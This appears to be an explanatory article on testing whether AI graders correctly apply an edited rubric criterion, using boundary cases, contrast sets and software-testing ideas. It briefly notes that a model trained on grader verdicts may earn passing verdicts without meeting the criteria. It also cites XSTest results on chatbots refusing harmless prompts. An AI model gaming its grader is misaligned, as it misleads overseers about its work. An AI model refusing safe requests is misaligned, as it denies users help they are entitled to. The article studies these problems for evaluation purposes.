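# Building boundary-case test sets to check how AI graders read a revised rubric criterion

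## AI graders, rubric criteria and what an edit changes

An AI grader is a language model that reads a response and a written requirement and judges whether the response meets the requirement. Researchers also call such a model an LLM judge, an autorater or a verifier. The requirement is called a criterion, and a rubric is the list of criteria that applies to a response. Developers use AI graders when no program can check an answer mechanically, as with medical advice or essays, and human graders would be too slow or expensive.

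People often revise rubrics, for example when a clinical guideline changes, two criteria turn out to contradict each other, or a requirement keeps penalising answers that experts consider good. A grader given the revised text may apply it, keep its old verdicts, or change its verdicts on responses that the revision shouldn't affect. A boundary-case test set is a small collection of conversations and responses near the boundary that the edit moves. Qualified people have decided the correct verdict for each response under both versions of the rubric.

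### How a verdict becomes a score

HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known physician-written rubric of this type. Each case pairs a conversation ending in a user's message with criteria that physicians wrote for it. The comparison table in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese clinical benchmark, lists 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive points for desirable content or negative points for errors and risks. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the range as −10 to 10, excluding zero.

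The grader handles one criterion at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench to Google's AI Overviews and sent each answer to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a separate request for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use the same design in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, because a model that judges several qualities together tends to conflate them.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, reprint most of the HealthBench grading prompt, which they used while adapting 79 of the conversations to Japanese healthcare. The prompt contains the conversation, the response as its last turn, and the criterion with its points. The grader must return a short explanation and a true or false. Anyone who edits a criterion should know a few of the prompt's rules:

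- If a criterion has several sentences or parts, the response must satisfy all of them.
- Items after "such as", "for example" or "including" are illustrations, and the response need not contain every one.
- "Met" does not mean "good". For a criterion worth −9, a true verdict means that the response did the bad thing.

A conversation's score is the sum of the points for met criteria divided by the total of the positive points. Suppose a rubric for a question about a rash gives +6 for advising the user to see a doctor, +4 for explaining how to care for the skin at home, and −5 for recommending leftover antibiotics. A response that meets only the home-care criterion scores 4/10, or 0.4. If the grader changes only its verdict on the doctor criterion to met, the score becomes 1.0.

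Developers also use these verdicts to train models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. In explicit aggregation the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula combines the weights. In implicit aggregation the grader sees the whole rubric and returns one overall number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an explicit formula under which a response also earns credit for avoiding bad behaviour:

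$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks it met and 0 otherwise. The rash response earns (4 + 5)/15 = 0.6 before the verdict switches and 1.0 after. With explicit aggregation, a tester can compare the verdict on each criterion before and after an edit, whereas implicit aggregation gives only the total to compare. A grader's failure to apply an edit also matters more in training than in evaluation, because the grader keeps rewarding the old behaviour until training ends.

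### Moving a threshold, changing a condition, rewording

Edits differ in which correct verdicts they change, and an edit that moves a threshold changes them only for responses that fall between the old threshold and the new one. One HealthBench rubric on postnatal depression deducted 9 points for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding but awarded 5 points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness. The physicians working with Hisada and colleagues resolved the contradiction by penalising only an increase "beyond an appropriate range", and the revised rubric mentions about 200–300 mg a day. The correct verdict therefore changes for advice to go from one cup of coffee to two, which is no longer penalised.

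An edit can also add or remove a condition or an exception. A rubric for a chest-pain conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, gave credit for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. The Japanese version requires 119, Japan's ambulance number. Hisada and colleagues graded the same 54 responses under both versions. None met the old criterion and 48 met the new one, an unusually large effect for an edit. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

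Finally, an equivalent rewrite rewords a criterion without changing its meaning, so every correct verdict stays the same. For example, "tells the user to see a doctor" is an equivalent rewrite of "advises the user to see a doctor". But rewording can easily change the meaning. Under HealthBench's grading rules, "names fever and chest pain as warning signs" requires both symptoms, while "names warning signs such as fever and chest pain" does not require both.

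Hisada and colleagues also measured how often verdicts changed between a plain machine translation of HealthBench and their localised version. They used only the 44 cases where the conversation was identical in both, and graded the same responses twice.

| Criterion in the localised version | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Identical text and points | 7.3% |
| Translated again, no substantive change | 10.7% |
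| Adapted to Japanese healthcare | 25.5% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% |

Larger changes in meaning produced more changed verdicts, as one would hope. But the physicians labelled responses under the localised version and not under the plain translation, so it is unknown how many of the changes were correct, or how many of the unchanged verdicts should have changed. The average score would have revealed very little about these changes. Across the same 44 cases, it rose by 0.018, with a confidence interval that includes zero, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

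### An invented edit, worked through

Separating correct changes from incorrect ones requires knowing what the edit should do in each case. Suppose the old criterion is "The response advises the user to see a doctor." The new criterion keeps that sentence and adds "This is not required if the user says a doctor has already assessed the problem." When the exception applies, the criterion counts as met.

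HealthBench contains real criteria of this general kind. *Does the Citation Matter?* identified them by keywords such as "see a doctor" and "primary care" and excluded them from one of its analyses.

For example, a user has had an itchy patch on the arm for two weeks. The conversation has two versions, which differ only in whether the user adds that a doctor looked at the patch on Monday and diagnosed eczema. There are also two responses. Both give the same explanation of how to moisturise the skin, but only one advises seeing a doctor. Pairing each conversation with each response gives four cases.

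| User says a doctor has assessed the problem | Response advises seeing a doctor | Correct verdict, old criterion | Correct verdict, new criterion | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Met | Met | Control |
| No | No | Not met | Not met | Control |
| Yes | Yes | Met | Met | Control |
| Yes | No | Not met | Met | Affected |

An affected case is a conversation and response whose correct verdict differs between the old and new criterion. Here, that happens only in the row where the user states the exception and the response omits the advice. A control case has the same correct verdict under both versions. Affected cases are usually rare among real responses, and some users will describe their contact with a doctor so vaguely that experts disagree about whether the exception holds, though it clearly holds for the eczema user.

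A grader could usually apply the old criterion by looking at the response alone, but the exception depends on something the user said. Varying only the responses therefore cannot test this edit, so the test set needs both a conversation where the user said it and one where they didn't.

A missed change is an affected case on which the grader keeps its old verdict. In the example, the grader still marks the fourth row as not met. HealthBench's prompt could encourage this error because it tells the grader to require every sentence of a criterion, and the new second sentence removes a requirement instead of adding one. A grader that applied the rule literally might look for something in the response to satisfy that sentence and find nothing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that a small open model often kept its verdict even after a much cruder edit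 that reversed a criterion's meaning.

An unintended change occurs when the grader's verdict on a control case changes after the edit. The grader might treat "not required" as "unwanted" and fail the response in the third row, which sends the eczema user back to a doctor. Or it might relax the requirement for everyone and pass the response in the second row, where no doctor has seen the patch. The second-row error is more dangerous because, in training, it would reward a model for omitting referrals that users need. An ordinary grading setup doesn't prevent either error. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RULERS*, which proposes locked and versioned rubrics, that a standard grader interprets the rubric afresh on every run. That includes the sentence the editor didn't change.

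Both definitions work best when the grader was right before the edit, so a tester should check this. Suppose the grader already marked the fourth row as met under the old criterion, perhaps because it generally favours helpful responses. It will keep that verdict under the new criterion and be correct, but this is no evidence that it applied the exception. Similarly, a changed verdict on a control case may correct an old mistake. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. On 819 decisions about chemistry students' answers, the grader that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised agreement to 80.7%, with 54 decisions becoming correct and 32 becoming wrong.

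The example also depends on how a criterion is scored when its exception holds. One convention counts the criterion as met, which gives the response all 6 of the criterion's points in the invented rubric. The alternative is to drop the criterion from the calculation, as Autorubric can do when its grader returns "cannot assess". A response to the eczema user that omits both the referral and the home-care advice scores 6/10 under the first convention and 0/4 under the second. A criterion with an exception should state which convention applies, because the grader cannot reliably infer it from "not required".

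### Run-to-run variation and kappa

A grader can change its verdict when someone runs the identical prompt again, and run-to-run variation is how often this happens. The 7.3% in the first row of the localisation results measures it. Part of that figure comes from the settings, since Hisada and colleagues ran their grader at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). Lowering the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), doing so cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

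Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero and found instability rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the grader. Those graders chose the better of two responses, so the rates may not apply to verdicts on single criteria. A second finding is probably more general. The main grader's rate was about 5% overall but around 40% on items where its verdict ever changed. Instability is concentrated in close calls, and boundary cases are close calls by design, so a rate measured on ordinary responses will likely be too low for them.

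A tester should therefore run every case several times under each version of the criterion. At a rate of 7.3%, the grader would change its verdict on about seven of 100 control cases between two runs of the same text, so nine changes after an equivalent rewrite would be almost no evidence that the rewrite had an effect. Repetition matters just as much on affected cases, because a single switch to the correct verdict may be luck.

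Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two graders, human or AI, that corrects for the agreement chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each grader kept its own overall proportion of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the Japanese study, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items. Since just under half of the final labels were "met", they would agree on about 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.51. The AI grader had a kappa of 0.70 against the labels that remained after further review of the physicians' disagreements. This much disagreement is normal for such material. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5%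 of 29,511 graded cases.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one verdict dominates. Physicians who reviewed the wording of the Japanese criteria agreed on 93.7% of them, yet kappa was close to zero. Almost every rating was "no issue", so chance alone would have produced nearly the same agreement.

A high kappa can also mislead. Suppose a test set has 95 control cases, split about evenly between met and not met, and five affected cases. A grader that judges every control case correctly but ignores the edit will match 95% of the correct verdicts and have a kappa of about 0.9, even though it misses every change the edit was meant to make. Missed changes therefore need their own count, out of the affected cases only, and unintended changes need a separate count, out of the controls.

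## Why a random sample of responses seldom tests an edit

Grading a few hundred recent responses under a revised criterion and comparing the verdicts with expert labels tests the edit only if the edit affects some of those responses. A narrow edit usually affects almost none of them.

### How many affected cases a random sample holds

The criterion that asks for advice to see a doctor now has an exception for users whom a doctor has already assessed. If 4% of users mention an earlier assessment and 10% of the responses to those users omit the advice (both rates are invented), the exception affects 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4%, of cases.

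A random sample of 300 cases then holds 1.2 affected cases on average. It has about a 30% chance (0.996³⁰⁰) of holding none and only about a 12% chance of holding three or more. A tester who finds none can't conclude that the edit is unimportant, because that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1%.

If a share $a$ of all cases is affected, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of at least one affected case is

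$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)}$$

For the running example this is 748. But one affected case is too few to estimate the share of missed changes. With 50 affected cases, a tester can estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points. A random sample would need about 12,500 cases to contain 50 affected ones on average, and someone would have to read all 12,500 to find them.

A random sample contains many control cases, but most of them are easy. Suppose that 5% of the responses to all other users omit the advice, which is a third invented rate. A sample of 300 then divides as follows.

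| User says a doctor has assessed the problem | Response advises seeing a doctor | Type of case | Expected number in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Control | 273.6 |
| No | No | Control | 14.4 |
| Yes | Yes | Control | 10.8 |
| Yes | No | Affected | 1.2 |

Over 90% of the sample falls in the first row, where a user without an assessment gets the advice and the exception is irrelevant. The more dangerous unintended change, where the grader drops the requirement for everyone, can appear only in the second row. If the grader made that mistake on one in ten of those cases, the sample would show one or two errors, about as many as run-to-run variation could produce.

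### How overall agreement hides a missed change

Testers usually report one number, the share of verdicts that match the expert labels. That number is a weighted average:

$$A = (1-a)\,A_{\text{control}} + a\,A_{\text{affected}}$$

With $a$ at 0.004, a grader that misses every affected case scores only 0.4 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical grader that gets them all right. At 92% agreement and 300 cases, the standard error (the typical random error in the estimate) is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 300), or about 1.6 points, which is four times the difference between the two graders. About 18,400 labelled cases would be needed for 0.4 points to equal two standard errors.

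The weighting can also hide a complete failure. If the longer wording happens to make the grader half a point more accurate on control cases, overall agreement goes up even though the grader never applies the exception.

A more careful tester would grade the same 300 responses before and after the edit and look at which verdicts changed. This removes the sampling error but leaves the run-to-run variation. At the 7.3% rate that Hisada and colleagues measured, about 22 of 300 verdicts would change between two runs of the same text. A grader that applied the exception perfectly would change about one more. Comparing average scores doesn't help either, because an affected case gains 6 of 10 points in the invented rubric, so a correct grader would raise the average score by 0.004 × 0.6, or 0.0024.

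An aggregate can also mislead because it comes from the wrong data. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits can preserve performance on a benchmark while accuracy on another kind of data falls by up to 27.9%.

### How earlier training removes the affected cases

The invented 10% omission rate is high for a model that the developer has already trained with the old criterion. Many training methods draw several responses to the same prompt, score each one, and make the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above the group's average. Under the old criterion, a response to the eczema user that omitted the referral lost 6 of 10 points. With groups of eight and an omission rate of 10%, about 57% of the groups for such users would contain at least one omission, and training on each of those groups would lower the rate.

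Suppose training on the old criterion teaches the model to avoid the responses that the edit permits, and the omission rate falls to 1%. The affected share then falls to 0.04%, and a random sample of 300 now has an 89% chance of containing no affected cases.

Studies of rubric-based training support the general pattern. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts and sampled eight scripts per request. As training went on, all eight scripts received full marks on more of the initial criteria. Their method replaced some of these criteria with new ones that still separated the scripts, but some of the replacements later stopped separating them too. Of the 846 replacements on which some scripts had initially lost marks and which came up again unchanged in the second pass through the data, 207 (24.5%) now gave all eight scripts full marks. *Reward-Adaptive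 Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) similarly reports that when every response in a group received the same rubric score, the reason was almost always that all of them met all the criteria, and hardly ever that all of them failed.

The evidence is mixed. *RuACT* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, again with eight responses per question. The share of criteria on which all eight got the same verdict stayed at about 59–61% at the checkpoints it reports. That share includes both criteria that every response satisfied and criteria that none did, so it could hide a shift from one to the other. All three studies rely on AI graders' verdicts, and a model may have learned to get passing verdicts without satisfying the criteria.

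The effect of this thinning depends on whether the edit loosens or tightens the criterion. An exception loosens a criterion, so it affects responses that failed the old version, and training has made those rare. A stricter criterion affects responses that passed the old version, which are common. If the new text required advice to see a doctor "within a week", it would affect responses that give the advice without a time limit, and a model trained on the old criterion produces many of those. Tian and colleagues' replacements behaved like stricter criteria. In 78.2% of 3,336 replacements, scripts that had all received full marks got different scores under the new criteria. Ordinary edits would probably do this less often, because the model that wrote the replacements was given the scripts and used to find differences between them.

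Rare cases can also become common after the test. Under the new criterion, both possible responses to the eczema user count as met, so the criterion no longer favours either one. Omissions will return if something else favours them, such as another criterion that rewards short answers. The grader will then have to grade many cases of a kind that was rare when the tester drew the sample. If the grader doesn't apply the exception, it will keep penalising omissions and they will stay rare, so later random samples will look as reassuring as the first.

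Tian and colleagues compared continued training from the same checkpoint under an original and a revised rubric. The revised rubric led to higher scores on a fixed set of quality measures for all three types of video they studied. The two versions therefore produced different outputs, although the scores don't show which kinds of script became more common. More generally, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model in training gradually produces responses unlike those its reward model was trained on, which can make the reward model's scores unreliable.

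*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found a related problem with judges trained on particular models' responses. They usually lost accuracy on responses from models weaker or stronger than those, and on one dataset the loss was larger when the responses came from stronger models. A grader that only follows a prompt may be less affected, but a tester still shouldn't assume that accuracy on last month's responses will carry over to the next model's.

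### Broad edits are different

None of this applies to an edit that changes the correct verdict for a large share of cases, because the required sample shrinks quickly as that share grows. The Japanese ambulance-number edit was one example. Another was the switch from a strict to a lenient safety policy in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

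| Share of cases affected | Expected number in 300 | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Sample to expect 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (running example, after training) | 0.12 | 7,488 | 125,000 |
| 0.4% (running example) | 1.2 | 748 | 12,500 |
| 4% | 12 | 74 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 60 | 14 | 250 |

The 20% in the last row comes from content moderation. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MFO-RedNotes from 50,000 public posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. All the posts concern antagonism between men and women, and expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. The policy change added four exemptions, for example for posts that give legal information without linking it to a public controversy, or that make factual statements about one individual without generalising to a whole gender. These exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 of the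 50,000 posts.

A change this broad is visible in overall results. Precision is the share of posts given a particular label that were labelled correctly. A model that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned averaged 77.2% precision across the four risk levels under the original policy and 65.1% after the change. Even a sample of 300 would probably reveal a drop of 12 points. The study's closest equivalent to an AI grader was a model given policy information but no examples in its prompt. Its precision was already poor and fell only from about 50% to 46%, which a sample of 300 could easily miss. But the sample would contain about 60 relabelled posts, so a tester could directly count how many of the changes the model missed.

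The 20% figure depends on how Lu and colleagues chose the posts. Every post comes from a single risk domain, and the paper describes no procedure for sampling posts within it. The researchers simulated the policy change for the benchmark, and they probably chose the share of affected posts rather than measuring it, since it is exactly 10,000 out of exactly 50,000. Ordinary traffic on the platform would contain a much smaller share of affected posts. If gender antagonism made up 2% of all posts, the same exemptions would change 0.4% of the correct labels, as in the running example.

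In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from the social platform Bluesky and asked models whether to flag each one, varying how much of the platform's policy they provided. The shortest version contained only definitions of the labels, and longer versions added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules, or both. Across these versions, 95% of the flagging decisions stayed the same for Gemma 4 and 96% for Qwen3.5, both open models.

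Human annotators judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, so for most posts there was little for the extra text to change. This makes the verdicts look very stable compared with the results on MFO-RedNotes. Where detailed rules did have an effect, it was large. They roughly halved the number of flags and raised the F1 score by up to 25%. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of unsafe posts that the model flags), and it doesn't count the many safe posts that the model correctly leaves unflagged.

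The same data contain an example of dilution. Bluesky's own moderation system caught 12% of the unsafe posts in the random sample and raised no false alarms. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the full policy in its prompt, caught 67%, and 55% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that each system agreed with the human annotators on about 98% of the posts, so the two would have looked almost the same by overall agreement, even though their F1 scores were 0.22 and 0.60.

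Majumdar and colleagues added detail to one policy and kept the human labels fixed throughout, so no correct verdict changed. The stable verdicts therefore don't show that the models ignored an edit. The researchers list the effect of real policy changes as an open question.

### Drawing more responses or asking for the right ones

If a sample holds too few affected cases, a tester can enlarge it, search a large pool for likely candidates, or construct the cases. Searching can greatly increase the share of affected cases. Majumdar and colleagues also selected 1,000 unmoderated Bluesky posts that closely resembled moderated ones, and 34.6% were unsafe, about 13 times the rate among random posts.

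Drawing more responses to the same questions is less productive. *RuACT* took criteria that none of eight responses had satisfied and sampled more responses from the same untrained model. At least one response satisfied the criterion in 17% of cases after 32 more attempts, and in 21% after 64. For 100 such pairs of question and criterion, putting the criterion in the prompt raised the share of responses that satisfied it from 1.13% to 91.25%. Generic instructions achieved only 3.38%, so the improvement came mostly from naming the specific behaviour. The model was small, and a stronger one might produce more of these responses without being given the criterion.

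For the running example, a tester could write a message from a user whose doctor has diagnosed eczema and ask a model to answer it without recommending another visit. Fifty variations would provide as many affected cases as 12,500 random responses. But responses written to order may differ from natural ones in other ways, such as announcing that no visit is necessary. The grader may react to that difference instead of the exception, so someone has to read the responses to check for it.

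Constructed cases can't show how often the situation arises, so the tester still needs a random sample to measure that. Suppose the grader misses the change in 40 of 50 constructed affected cases, and affected cases make up 0.4% of real traffic. About 0.32% of all verdicts will then be wrong because of missed changes. If later training makes omissions ten times as common among users with an earlier assessment, that share will rise to about 3.2%.

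## Contrast sets: small expert edits that change the correct answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed constructing test cases by hand, editing an existing item as little as possible so that its correct answer changes. A contrast set is a small group of these variants around one item, each with its own correct answer. The models in the study mostly classified text, answered questions or parsed sentences. Newer models have superseded them, so the older models' scores are weak evidence about today's AI graders, but the design still works.

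### Gaps in ordinary test sets

Researchers usually collect one dataset and split it at random into training and test sets, so any quirk of the people who wrote the data appears in both. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appeared in pairs that contradicted each other and almost never in pairs where one sentence followed from the other. A model could score well by relying on those words, without understanding either sentence. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help, because the new data would have the same quirks.

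A small edit exposes this kind of shortcut because it changes the correct answer while keeping most of the wording. MATRES, one of the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited, asks which of two events in a text happened first. One original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so her selection came before the progression. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the answer. Another variant moves the "once" clause to the front, which leaves the answer unchanged. A model that assumes events happened in the order the text mentions them gets the original wrong, and one that assumes selection always precedes a career gets the "before" variant wrong.

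In most cases, the people who had built the dataset made the edits. They listed the phenomena it was meant to test, then edited items from the test set to target those phenomena. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes, though edits to parsed sentences took 10 to 15.

### Local decision boundaries and contrast consistency

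Let $x$ be the original item, $d$ a measure of the distance between two items, and $\epsilon$ a small limit. Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around $x$ as the set of all nearby items $x'$ with their correct answers $y'$:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that $y'$ differs from the correct answer to $x$. If $\hat{y}(x')$ is the model's answer, the model passes the contrast set when

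$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

Contrast consistency is the share of sets that the model passes. In the reported results, a pass also required the right answer on the original item. The definition doesn't specify how to measure $d$, and the editors judged what counted as a small change.

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Five are shown here, each with its average set size, calculated from the published counts.

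| Dataset and task | Items per set, with the original | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 2 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions on a passage | 5.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| DROP: numerical questions on a passage | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 2.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6% |
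| UD English: which word does a phrase attach to? | 2 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

The model might have scored lower because the edited items were harder or had wrong answers. To check, some of the researchers answered items that others in the group had edited, from four datasets. Their scores fell by only 0.4 points on IMDb, where the model lost 9.6. On Quoref, which tests what pronouns refer to, the humans lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so some of the model's drop on Quoref probably comes from harder or faulty items.

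### A contrast set for an edited criterion

For an AI grader, a tester can edit the criterion, the conversation or the response while holding the other two fixed.

In the running example's affected case, the user with the itchy patch says "A doctor looked at it on Monday and said it's eczema", and the response doesn't advise seeing a doctor. To create a conversation where the exception doesn't hold, the tester can change the user's sentence to "My teenage son looked at it on Monday and said it's eczema." Deleting the sentence would also remove the word "eczema", and a grader might be reacting to that word.

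| Case | Edit | Criterion | Who looked at the patch | Response advises seeing a doctor | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | New | A doctor | No | Met |
| 2 | Criterion of case 1 | Old | A doctor | No | Not met |
| 3 | Conversation of case 1 | New | The user's son | No | Not met |
| 4 | Response of case 3 | New | The user's son | Yes | Met |

The edit to the response has to start from the conversation about the son, because under the new criterion the advice makes no difference once a doctor has assessed the patch.

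A grader that ignores the exception gets case 1 wrong, and one that drops the requirement for everybody gets case 3 wrong. But a grader that reads "not required" as "unwanted" gets all four cases right. Catching this misreading takes a fifth case, in which a doctor has seen the patch and the response advises another visit anyway. The correct verdict is still "met", so a contrast set sometimes needs an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict, like the reordered sentence about Colonel Collins.

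Gardner and colleagues took their original items from an existing test set, which keeps the edited items close to realistic data. A tester can do the same with the invented random sample of 300. In about 14 of its cases, the user has not been assessed and the response doesn't give the advice. Adding a sentence saying that a doctor has assessed the user turns each of these into an affected case. In about 11 more, the user has been assessed and the response gives the advice, so deleting the advice has the same effect. Someone should reread the edited cases, since a response that speculates about what a rash might be will look odd if a doctor has already diagnosed it.

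### Boundary tests in software

Software engineers had developed similar methods decades earlier. In boundary-value analysis, a tester divides the possible inputs into regions where a program should behave differently, then picks a pair of inputs for each border, one just on each side. If the programmer put the border in the wrong place, at least one input in the pair is likely to fall in the wrong region.

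A test case close to the border can still miss an error. Hierons, in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, gives the example of a utility company that takes 20% off the electricity bill of customers who buy at least a certain amount of water. A test with exactly that amount of water and no electricity can't detect a misplaced threshold, because the electricity bill is zero with or without the discount. The eczema example can fail in the same way. If a tester changes the doctor to the son but uses a response that advises seeing a doctor, the result will be "met" both times, whether or not the grader understands the exception.

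Reid (1997), in *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing*, compared the three methods on about 20,000 lines of aircraft software. Boundary-value analysis was the most effective, and matching it would have taken around 50,000 random tests. Eight random tests per module were enough to match equivalence partitioning, a simpler method that picks inputs from anywhere in each region.

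Condition coverage, another software technique, can be used to count the cases an edit needs. A NASA tutorial (2001) explains modified condition/decision coverage, the version that applies to the most safety-critical aircraft software. Testers must show that changing each condition in a logical expression, with the others fixed, changes the outcome. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) calls the two tests that show this for a condition an independence pair. Programmers still use the technique, and *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes how version 14 of that compiler supports it.

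The new criterion has the form "A or B", where A means that the response gives the advice and B means that the user reports a doctor's assessment. NASA uses the same expression to illustrate weak testing. If one test has A true and B false, and the other has both false, the outcome changes as it should, but the two tests can't distinguish "A or B" from "A" alone, which is the old criterion. Those two combinations make up 96% of the random sample described earlier.

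An expression with $n$ conditions generally needs at least $n+1$ tests. Counting the version of the criterion as a third condition gives a minimum of four, the number of cases in the table. Testing every combination takes $2^n$ tests, or eight here, which is manageable and includes the fifth case. With ten conditions, the minimum would be 11 tests and the full set would be 1,024.

Unlike a program, a language model grader may apply the same condition differently depending on how the user phrases the sentence about the doctor. The tester should therefore write several contrast sets for each boundary, each with different wording.

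### HateCheck and XSTest

Two later test suites applied the idea to content moderation and to chatbots' refusals. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detection models on 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, 18 of hateful texts and 11 of non-hateful ones. The researchers wrote each non-hateful text by minimally changing a hateful one, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants".

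The two commercial models made opposite kinds of errors. Google Jigsaw's Perspective was right on 98.6% of the explicit statements of hatred but only 54.0% of the positive statements about the same groups. SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat, was right on 7.9% of the hateful statements and 100% of the positive ones. A test with only one of these two kinds of text would have made one of the models look nearly perfect. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages but had to leave out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

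*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe contrasts, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. A Mistral model without safety instructions refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests, which the safe prompts alone would not have shown. These models are obsolete too, but a test of the doctor exception that contained only affected cases would have the same problem, because a grader that marked everything as met would pass it.

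### Why consistency depends on set size

A grader that applies the old criterion to everything gets three of the four eczema cases right. Across sets built this way, its accuracy is 75%, but its contrast consistency is zero because it gets one case wrong in every set. Consistency is therefore much better than accuracy at revealing that a grader has missed the revision.

But consistency also falls as sets get larger, even if the grader stays the same. If a grader grades a share $p$ of items correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every item in a set of $k$ right with probability $p^k$. With 90% accuracy and four items per set, that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

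| Items per set | 80% accurate | 90% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% | 66% |

A 90% accurate grader tested on sets of four and a 95% accurate one tested on sets of eight would both score 66% for consistency. A consistency figure is close to meaningless without the set size, and if a tester adds a fifth case to every set, the new figure isn't comparable with the old one.

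Errors aren't always independent, either. On UD English, independent errors would have given a consistency of 0.647 × 0.460, or about 30%, but the parser's consistency was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues explain that the parser favoured one attachment for a given group of words, whatever followed. For example, it favoured the same attachment in "They demanded talks with" whether the next words were "local US commanders" or "great urgency". It therefore tended to get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. A grader that ignores an edit fails in the same way.

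On BoolQ, by contrast, the model's consistency was 59.0%, well above the roughly 17% that independent errors would have given. Its mistakes probably clustered in certain passages, so it failed some sets badly and passed many others completely. A tester can detect either pattern by reporting missed and unintended changes as separate counts alongside the consistency figure.

Run-to-run variation lowers consistency further. In the Japanese study, two runs of the same text differed on 7.3% of verdicts. If every verdict is equally unstable, each has about a 3.8% chance of departing from the grader's usual answer. A grader whose usual answer is always correct would then fail about 14% of sets of four in a single run. Taking the majority verdict over several runs removes most of these failures.

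### Whose boundary the edits follow

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, because they know best what the dataset is meant to test. The disadvantage is that the cases will follow the creators' own idea of the boundary. Suppose the person who added the doctor exception considers a nurse's assessment equivalent to a doctor's and labels such a case as met. A grader that reads the word "doctor" in the criterion literally will then appear to be wrong, although the label is at fault.

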